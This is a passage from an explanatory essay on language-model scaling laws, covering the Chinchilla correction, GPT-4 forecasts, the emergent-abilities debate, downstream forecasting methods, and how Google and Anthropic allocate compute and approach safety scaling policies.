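It gives a size exponent of 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. All three methods now agree, so correcting the mistake strengthened DeepMind's main result. The mistake had not harmed Chinchilla because DeepMind chose a size that the two sound methods supported.

The individual constants are less certain than the ratio. The constant 2085.43 has a standard error of 1,293, because quite different combinations of constants fit the runs almost equally well. The corrected fit also raises the estimate of irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82 nats. This is a large revision, since Chinchilla's loss on that fit is only 0.16 nats above the irreducible loss.

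*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) then tested how much the conclusions depended on details of the original analysis. It perturbed the method and results in several ways and found that DeepMind's guidance still held.

The form of the equation is less certain. It adds the penalties for a small model and for limited data as if neither affected the other. *Skaling* (2026) combines exponents like Chinchilla's with the coupling between size and data in the 2020 formula. On one large set of runs, the combined formula's prediction error for larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. But when the fit used the full grid of runs, the two formulas were about equally accurate on the furthest extrapolations.

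### Finding the optimum for Chinchilla's budget

The corrected formula shows why the two models differed. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 ≈ 2.00

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.97

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from its limited data. Chinchilla's smaller size added 0.03 nats, and its extra data removed 0.06.

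To find the best split, start from C = 6ND, so that D = C/(6N). By Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition, a 1% increase in size and a 1% increase in data reduce the loss equally at the best split:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D by C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

αA is 0.3478 × 482.01 = 167.6, and βB is 0.3658 × 2085.43 = 762.9. Their ratio is 0.2198. The sum of the exponents is 0.7136, so the first factor is 0.2198^(1/0.7136) ≈ 0.1196. With a budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, C/6 is 9.83 × 10²². Raising this to the power 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.5126 gives about 6.11 × 10¹¹. Multiplying the two factors gives N ≈ 7.3 × 10¹⁰, or 73 billion parameters. The number of tokens is D = 9.83 × 10²² / 7.3 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.3 trillion, or 18 per parameter.

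Chinchilla was therefore almost exactly the right size, though a somewhat larger or smaller model would have made little difference. According to the formula, a model half or twice the best size, trained with the same compute, has a loss only 0.005 nats higher. Wasting a sixth of the compute would raise the loss by about as much.

The formula probably understates how much better Chinchilla was. DeepMind measured an improvement of 0.024 bits per byte on ordinary web pages, or roughly 0.07 to 0.08 nats per token, while the formula predicts 0.03. The better optimizer and test passages that appeared in the larger training set may each explain part of the difference.

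### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Everyone who has corrected the 2020 experiments puts the size exponent near 0.5 rather than 0.73, but they disagree about which mistake produced the higher number.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed OpenAI's learning-rate schedule, which lasted about 130 billion tokens for every model. Losses recorded partway through those runs were higher than a shorter schedule would have produced, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. They wrote that this "eventually contributes" to favouring model size. They also suspected that scale played a part, because the curve of best achievable loss against compute bends slightly, and a slope fitted to very small models is therefore misleading.

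*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap to how OpenAI counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables, which hold one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. These tables make up a small fraction of a large model's parameters, but can make up more than half of a small model's.

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A model with 4 layers of 256 units has about 3 million parameters in its layers and 13 million in its embedding table. One with 12 layers of 768 units has about 85 million in its layers and 39 million in its table. The total grows 7.7-fold, from 16 to 124 million, but the count without embeddings grows 27-fold. If both models are compute-optimal, their data also grows 7.7-fold. A researcher who ignores the embedding tables will calculate that compute grows 27 × 7.7 ≈ 208-fold, and conclude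 that size grows as C^0.62 when the true exponent is 0.50. The error is larger for smaller models.

Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and OpenAI's way of counting parameters, and got exponents close to OpenAI's. The counting error could therefore have produced most of the gap between the two studies' exponents. The simulation assumed the Chinchilla law, however, so it cannot rule out other causes.

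*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, went further by training models. The team first reproduced OpenAI's law on two collections of web text, then looked for changes that would turn it into DeepMind's. They needed three:

- OpenAI had ignored the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. As with the embedding tables, this matters most in small models.
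- The warmup was too long for small models. It took up a large share of any short run, so with a small budget the best choice seemed to be a very small model that trained for longer. The effect faded at larger budgets, which made the best size appear to rise too steeply.
- OpenAI had not tuned the optimizer's settings separately for each model size.

With all three corrected, the result agreed closely with Chinchilla's. But Porian and colleagues also found that even a constant learning rate reproduced DeepMind's law, so lowering the rate carefully was not essential. This contradicts Hoffmann and colleagues' main explanation. DeepMind's experiments still show that a schedule more than 25% too long noticeably raises the loss. The two findings are compatible if a poor schedule raises every model's loss by a similar amount, because the best model size for each budget would then not change.

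The two 2024 studies disagree less. Both attribute the error at least partly to the parts of the network that grow with the vocabulary, but Pearce and Song treat this as the primary cause, while Porian and colleagues also needed changes to warmup and tuning to correct it. The studies may partly have been explaining different numbers. Porian and colleagues point out that OpenAI's raw exponent was 0.88 and became 0.73 only after later processing. The raw exponent leaves a larger gap to explain, which could have more causes. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they reproduced the error in trained models and then removed it.

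The learning-rate explanation resurfaced in July 2026, when Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI, published a blog post called "Scaling Laws, Honestly". The Chinese news outlet 新智元 reported it as a scandal that had wasted a trillion's worth of compute, under the headline *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. According to the article, the post opened by stating that the original scaling law was wrong because of a bug. In the article's account of the argument, all the models had the same limit of about 130 billion tokens, and the learning rate fell towards zero as they approached it. Their progress therefore levelled off, and the researchers took this to mean that more data would not help. The 2020 paper's remark that its results were "largely independent of learning rate schedule" was true under that limit, but not for the unlimited data that the law was supposed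 to describe.

The mechanism is plausible. OpenAI's rule favoured size because the loss seemed to settle quickly with more updates, and a learning rate that fell too soon would create that impression. But Almeida's explanation is essentially the one Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, and Porian and colleagues' experiments count against it. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), which reviews the affair, makes this objection and reports that Almeida admits missing the problem while at OpenAI and asks only for a corrective note on the paper. Almeida was partly arguing against the more common view, discussed by Weng in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), that the results differ because the two groups counted parameters differently. If "bug" means a specific mistake that biased the result, the missing last layer fits that description better than the learning rate does.

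### What the error cost

Sander Dieleman, a DeepMind researcher quoted in 新智元's article, said the mistake had probably led the industry to waste a great deal of compute on oversized, undertrained models. The corrected formula gives an estimate of how much. The last column of this table shows the compute each model used divided by the compute an optimal split would have needed for the same loss.

| Model | Parameters and tokens | Predicted loss | Best split for the same compute | Compute used, relative to an optimal split |
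|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion, 300 billion | 2.01 | 53 billion, 1.0 trillion | 1.6 times |
| Gopher | 280 billion, 300 billion | 2.00 | 67 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.0 times |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion, 270 billion | 1.99 | 89 billion, 1.6 trillion | 2.9 times |
| PaLM | 540 billion, 780 billion | 1.95 | 154 billion, 2.7 trillion | 1.7 times |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 73 billion, 1.3 trillion | 1.0 times |

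The calculation assumes that every developer used DeepMind's text and methods, so the figures are rough. Developers wasted about half the total compute they used to train the four oversized models. The extra parameters also made these models more expensive for users to run.

Developers would have wasted more compute if they had followed OpenAI's rule exactly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts the rule into N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73, which for Chinchilla's compute budget gives a model of about 810 billion parameters trained on only 120 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, such a model would use 6.5 times as much compute as necessary. DeepMind's own reading of the rule gives a smaller model, of about 490 billion parameters, which would use 3.4 times as much as necessary. On either reading, the multiple grows with the budget. At 10²⁵ FLOP it would be between 8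 and 17, so the field was fortunate that DeepMind found the error when the largest training runs were still well below that budget.

PaLM, which Google released shortly after Chinchilla, beat it on a range of tasks despite a poor split of compute between parameters and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, wrote that their law predicted this because PaLM used about five times as much compute. They calculated that Google would have done better still with 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens.

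### How teams changed their plans

The correction meant that AI teams had to plan for text as carefully as for chips. OpenAI had more text than it needed to train GPT-3, but DeepMind was already repeating text to train Chinchilla, going through its main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. DeepMind estimated from training curves that a compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size would need about 4 trillion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters about 21 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues called for larger datasets, but expected them to help only if the text was of high quality. They also thought a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for any budget below about 10²⁶ FLOP, which gave teams a strong reason to stop competing on parameter counts.

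Google researchers studied the question again for PaLM 2 in 2023 and also found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reached a similar conclusion in 2024, though Besiroglu and colleagues note that its results depended on data quality, with fewer tokens per parameter being optimal when the text was better.

Other teams adopted the fixed-budget method to find their own ratio. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied it to models that fill in many missing tokens at once instead of predicting the next one. From nine budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP, it estimated that LLaDA, an earlier model of this type, should have had 15 billion parameters and been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, instead of the 8 billion and 2.3 trillion its developers used. The estimated ratio is 80 tokens per parameter, so a team that borrowed Chinchilla's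 20 would have built a model about twice the right size.

For ordinary language models, training on 20 tokens per parameter still took the least compute to reach a given loss. From 2023, some developers trained on far more tokens per parameter because a smaller model would save more compute in use than the extra training required. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

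## OpenAI, 2023: forecasting GPT-4 before training it

A team could use the Chinchilla results to divide its compute between parameters and training text, but not to predict what the finished model could do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published forecasts of the model's loss and its success at writing code, both based on much smaller models. The method for forecasting loss has held up well since, but researchers still disagree about how far they can forecast abilities in the same way.

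### The loss forecast

OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their final losses, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very closely. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results from it.

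The test text was OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training set. Public text would have made a weaker test because copies of it can end up in the training data, as some did with GPT-3.

OpenAI gave no figure for the forecast's error. It also withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, data and training compute, citing competition and safety. Its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot redo the fit. In 2026 Marin, an open research project, ran a similar test and released the models. It registered a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series, which had 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a hosted copy of the project's own description, reports an error under 0.2% for the forecast, which was based on runs that used 300 times less compute. Marin extrapolated much less far than OpenAI did, but anyone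 can check its result.

### The coding forecast

HumanEval is a set of 164 problems that ask a model to write a short Python function, which a program then tests. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI took models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and fitted

−mean[log(pass rate)] = α·C^−k

where α and k are positive constants and the mean is over a group of problems. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds, and it shrinks as a power of compute, much as reducible loss does. Suppose it starts at 3 and falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. The typical pass rate then goes from 5% to 9%, 15% and 22%.

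The formula fails for a problem that a small model never solves, because the pass rate is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. The published chart covers only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

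The forecast therefore covered problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. It gave no information about performance on the 15 hardest problems, where success would have been the best evidence of a new ability.

OpenAI also identified a task on which simple extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the outcome suggested the opposite. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

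### Committing to a single run

OpenAI could not tune GPT-4 by trial and error, so it built software and training methods that behaved predictably across scales, and used small models to make what decisions it could. A hundred runs, each using 1/10,000 of the final run's compute, add up to only 1% of that compute.

The fitted curve also helps a team find mistakes. If the small models' losses don't fall on a smooth curve, something in the recipe probably works at one model size but not another, and the team can fix it before paying for the large run. If the large model's loss is well above the curve, the team should look for a fault before concluding that scaling has stopped working. When the losses do follow the curve, managers can weigh the expected improvement against the price of the large run.

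OpenAI made its published forecast of GPT-4's loss after the training run had started. The forecast is therefore evidence that the engineering worked, but it isn't a record of how the company decided to spend money on the run. OpenAI presumably had earlier versions of the curve. It wrote that it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future training runs began.

Later work explains why it makes sense to tune on small models. For *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters, varying the learning rate and other settings. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. About 8% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters,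 compared with 28% at 134 million. Trying too few combinations on small models can therefore distort or hide the curve, while a large model can still train well with settings that are slightly off. Applying the point about large models to GPT-4 is an extrapolation, because the models tested were tiny by comparison.

### Emergent abilities

Nine months before GPT-4's release, Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of them from Google, argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities could not be forecast from small models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart of score against compute, the score for such an ability stays near the level of guessing and then rises sharply.

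"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP to rise above that level. On the exam questions of MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. Better data or training might lower these thresholds.

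A lack of improvement with scale can mislead a team about what to build. GPT-3 had done no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. Techniques can also start to help only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat asking for the answer alone only when training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP, so a team that tested the idea only on small models would have dropped it.

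Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that harsh scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose a sum has an answer ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. Suppose also that the loss on each answer token halves with each tenfold increase in model size, which is a power law with no jumps.

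| Model size, relative to the smallest | Loss per answer token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, the next about two, the third 14 and the fourth 37. A chart of these scores looks as if an ability appears suddenly, although the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start. Real tokens are not independent, as the three researchers acknowledge, but the pattern resembles the published charts.

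They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold access to. When they scored multiplication and addition answers by the number of wrong tokens, instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than guessing. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that supplied many of the claimed jumps. More than 92% of those jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, which gave credit only for matching the target text exactly or for ranking the correct option first. The arithmetic curves have few points because only four GPT-3 models were available, but the BIG-Bench result is hard to explain if the jumps come from the models alone.

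Some objections concern whether partial credit measures anything useful. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the dispute to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump rises gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Someone who needs a long calculation or a working program likewise cares whether the whole result is correct.

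Other evidence suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues rescored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test using two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer). Both measures still remained flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved.

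The critique is useful for planning even if some jumps are real. A team can forecast a quantity that changes smoothly and convert it into the score it cares about, as OpenAI did with the logarithm of the pass rate. The conversion is the difficult part. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on the correct answers improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the scores were still flat, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

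### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

Schaeffer returned to the conversion problem with Schoelkopf and other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They studied five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and traced how a benchmark turns a model's probabilities into a score.

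A model assigns only part of its probability to the options in a multiple-choice question. The benchmark compares the options and counts the answer as correct if the right one has the highest probability. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2%, one wrong option 1%, and the other options almost nothing. A larger model gives the first two 4% and 5%. The probability of the right option has doubled, so the loss on it has fallen, but its share of the probability among the options has dropped from 67% to 44%, and the benchmark now marks the answer wrong.

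For each question, the researchers measured how closely the score tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. When they scored the right answer relative to the other options, the share fell to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, which had removed jumps in the 2023 study, did not restore the lost correlation, so a smooth score can still be hard to predict. To forecast a multiple-choice result, a team also needs to forecast how much probability the model will give to particular wrong answers, and ordinary scaling laws do not cover that.

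### Two steps or one

Meta faced the same problem in planning the largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its two-step method. Meta first trained models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted a straight line relating training compute to the normalised loss on the correct answers to a benchmark. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. Meta used the first fit to estimate the large model's expected loss and the second to convert that loss into a forecast of its accuracy.

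Small models have low accuracy, so they provide little data on the upper part of the S-curve. Meta covered that part with data from its older Llama 2 models, which had been trained with more compute. This assumes that a given loss corresponds to the same accuracy for models trained on different text with a different tokenizer. Other groups have since used ladders of small models for both steps, with about 1% of the target model's compute, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

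Researchers at Apple concluded that the intermediate step does more harm than good. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

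−log(Q) = A/C^α

This closely resembles OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, but it uses accuracy on a whole benchmark instead of averaging over individual problems. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that random guessing scores zero.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to forecast the larger ones. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ's science questions and 0.7 on ARC Challenge to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by about 2% of the true score on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 6% to 7%. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to compounding, because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy.

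Apple's conditions favoured an accurate forecast. The largest run used at most 6.7 times the compute of the runs in the fit, compared with 1,000 times for OpenAI's coding forecast. Apple also dropped runs that scored within five points of random guessing, so the fit included little of the flat part of the curve. When the researchers trained on ordinary web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing.

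Five months earlier, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

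Small changes in the experiment could also change the result. Models trained on one collection of web text had lower loss on web pages than models trained on another, but higher loss on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer choices.

The two sets of results contradict each other less than they seem to. The 39% counts curve shapes, while Apple measured forecasting errors, so the figures are not comparable. The first study classes a task that stays flat and then rises sharply as irregular, although Apple's S-shaped formula might fit the upper part of that curve well. The tasks also differ, since Apple chose twelve popular benchmarks and included code and mathematics in its training text. Both groups found that a fitted law applies to a particular training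 recipe. This limits a developer that keeps its data and methods fixed, as OpenAI did, less than a researcher comparing models from several sources, but the developer still has to establish for each task that the trend exists.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a network that learns to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for fitted S-curves. Because it needs scores from early in a model's training, it is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

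### Forecasting from models that score zero

None of these methods helps much when small models fail every question, as they do on the tests that frontier developers care about most. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models help in small, increasing amounts. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, showed it the whole solution with some words hidden, or combined its predictions for each token with those of a stronger model. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it. They fitted one formula relating accuracy to both compute and help, and used it to forecast a larger model's score without help.

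The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. With the stronger-model method, a formula fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of that model's compute, predicted this score to within three points. A standard fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the standard fit used the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to predict a score of nearly 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12%.

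van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on models that already existed, whereas OpenAI had registered its coding forecasts in advance. The method also needs reliable worked solutions, which are hard to obtain for problems at the limit of what anyone can solve. Chance differences between small training runs matter too. The Delphi forecasts with the stronger-model method had an average error of 3.3 points when the researchers trained most of the small models three times from different random starting points, and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size.

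## How Google, Anthropic and OpenAI divide staff and compute

A forecast like OpenAI's for GPT-4 is most useful to an organisation that can put a large share of its chips and staff behind one model. OpenAI could do this in 2020, when it gave at least half of its compute to GPT-3. Google had far more chips, and its researchers had invented the transformer, but it found this harder because it let individuals choose much of what they worked on.

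### Google: from a market in chips to Gemini

Google Brain, a research group in California, let researchers pursue their own projects with little supervision. Each received credits to buy time on Google's chips, at a price that varied with demand. Former Google researchers Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie described the system in a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. Researchers with larger projects pooled their credits, and some used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

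In an interview summarized in Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan blames this market for Google's failure to build GPT-3 first. He recalled that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade about 20 colleagues to stop working. According to Chartable's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a listing for the same interview, Luan was roughly the 30th person OpenAI hired and later led Google's language-model work and co-led Brain.

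The credit market is probably only part of the explanation. Brain trained large models under it, including T5 with 11 billion parameters in 2019. DeepMind had a more top-down structure but didn't publish Gopher, its answer to GPT-3, until December 2021. Its leaders could have ordered a giant language model earlier if they had believed in one. Gwern described DeepMind in 2020 as a laboratory that expected to invent the parts of intelligence one at a time, which fits that delay better than a shortage of credits does.

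Running two laboratories also had drawbacks. In spring 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, and within days Google released PaLM, which had far too many parameters for its training data according to that result. Google was funding two separate programmes to build very large models when OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November.

In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind to catch up with rivals. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, took charge of the new unit. Jeff Dean, who had long led Brain, became Google's chief scientist. His first task was to help lead work on a series of large models that handle images and other media as well as text. Google released the first, Gemini, that December.

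The merged laboratory gives its leading models priority over individual research. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says company leaders make sure Google DeepMind has the chips it needs for those models. Individual researchers still have a pool of compute, but it shrinks when a large model is training. Dai told Bloomberg that one such run in 2024 stopped some research projects for about three months, which led some people to give up their work. Researchers who want more chips now tend to propose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that researchers who don't join the big training run could be left without chips.

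### The case for the older arrangement

Scaling laws give the managers of a flagship model an advantage in any argument over chips, because they can predict roughly how much a further tenfold increase in compute will reduce the loss. Nobody can make that prediction for an untried idea. A company that allocates chips by expected return will therefore tend to underfund new ideas, even if some of them would change the scaling curve.

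Brain's record supports this argument. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most AI progress as incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The two exceptions it gives are the transformer and the mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. Researchers at Brain, the kind of laboratory Google has since closed, helped invent the transformer and adapted the much older mixture-of-experts idea to large language networks. A former Brain researcher's essay, *Why did Google Brain exist?*, adds that open-ended research helped Google recruit, because famous scientists attracted the thousands of ordinary machine-learning engineers it needed. The essay describes the author's own team, which worked on smell, as partly a prestige project.

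The merged laboratory has also overlooked some areas of research. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on AlphaGo and Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stages after pretraining, and expected reinforcement learning to be the next frontier. He left in 2024 to found a company with another DeepMind researcher. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model built on large-scale reinforcement learning. Dai left after finding that Gemini couldn't tell from a photograph of a board game who was winning, and concluding that he would never get the chips to fix it.

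These witnesses all founded or joined start-ups, so they have reason to think Google undervalued their ideas. Nobody interviewed the researchers whose abandoned projects would have failed. Admirers of the older arrangement also tend to overlook that Google Brain, though good at producing ideas, was poor at backing them. All eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by the end of 2023, though one later returned, and OpenAI was the first to train a transformer with 175 billion parameters.

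### Anthropic: why a safety company builds frontier models

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Dario Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish had co-written the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, and Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

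In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic explained why this purpose required it to build the most capable models it could. The argument starts from the scaling laws, which predict that models improve steadily with more compute. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came mostly from using about 250 times as much compute, and Anthropic expected the largest training runs to grow another thousandfold in five years. If the laws held, the next jump would be bigger than the one that produced GPT-3, and nobody knew how to train such systems to be reliably safe.

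Anthropic argued that researchers had to work with large models, because the most serious problems might appear only in models close to human ability, and because some safety methods work only when the model is already capable. For instance, a method in which a model criticises its own answers fails if the model can't recognise a bad answer. Anthropic (2026) restated the point as a need for close contact with frontier systems, and also applied it to research on the economy and society.

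Dario Amodei's account of the group that left OpenAI is consistent with this. He says its members' faith in scale made them feel more urgency about their other belief, that scale alone was not enough.

The case rests on loss falling smoothly with scale while particular abilities may arrive without warning. A company can therefore expect much stronger models and plan for them, but it has to test for each ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Anthropic researchers, makes both points. In a policy post calling for more money for NIST, the American standards agency, Anthropic likewise warned that some risks emerge abruptly when developers train larger models. Researchers dispute whether abilities emerge abruptly, and the evidence is mixed, but all-or-nothing scoring suits a regulator or developer worried about help with weapons.

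This view also shaped Anthropic's experiments. Its researchers planned to deliberately train dangerous traits into models too small to do harm, so that they could study the traits before they appeared in large models. In a 2022 study, they also measured how safety changed with size by having people try to provoke harmful answers from models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to provoke, while other kinds showed no clear trend.

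In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter security and safeguards once a model crossed certain thresholds of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. The first version required tests for those abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better methods as extra computation. Anthropic proposed to track it partly through the loss, which falls by about 7% with each fourfold increase under the 2020 law. Anthropic was in effect using a scaling law to schedule its tests. In May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons.

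### Does this speed up the race?

Critics object that a safety company at the frontier adds another competitor. It has to raise money, sell its models and improve them quickly enough to keep its customers, and each release pushes its rivals to move faster. Anthropic's premise shows that safety researchers should have access to frontier models, but not that they need a separate company to get it, since they could in principle work at one that already builds them.

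Anthropic's main answer is that others will build such models anyway, so it is better if some leading developers take the danger seriously and set standards that the rest feel pressure to match. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The company also points to its restraint with the first Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and kept for research instead of releasing. It gave up the delay once ChatGPT had made such systems public. Anthropic has since asked for outside constraints. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that publishing safety practices is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role, and in September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown.

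The evidence from 2026 favours one of the critics' claims, that Anthropic is adding to the pace of AI development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the company is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Outsiders can't check it in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

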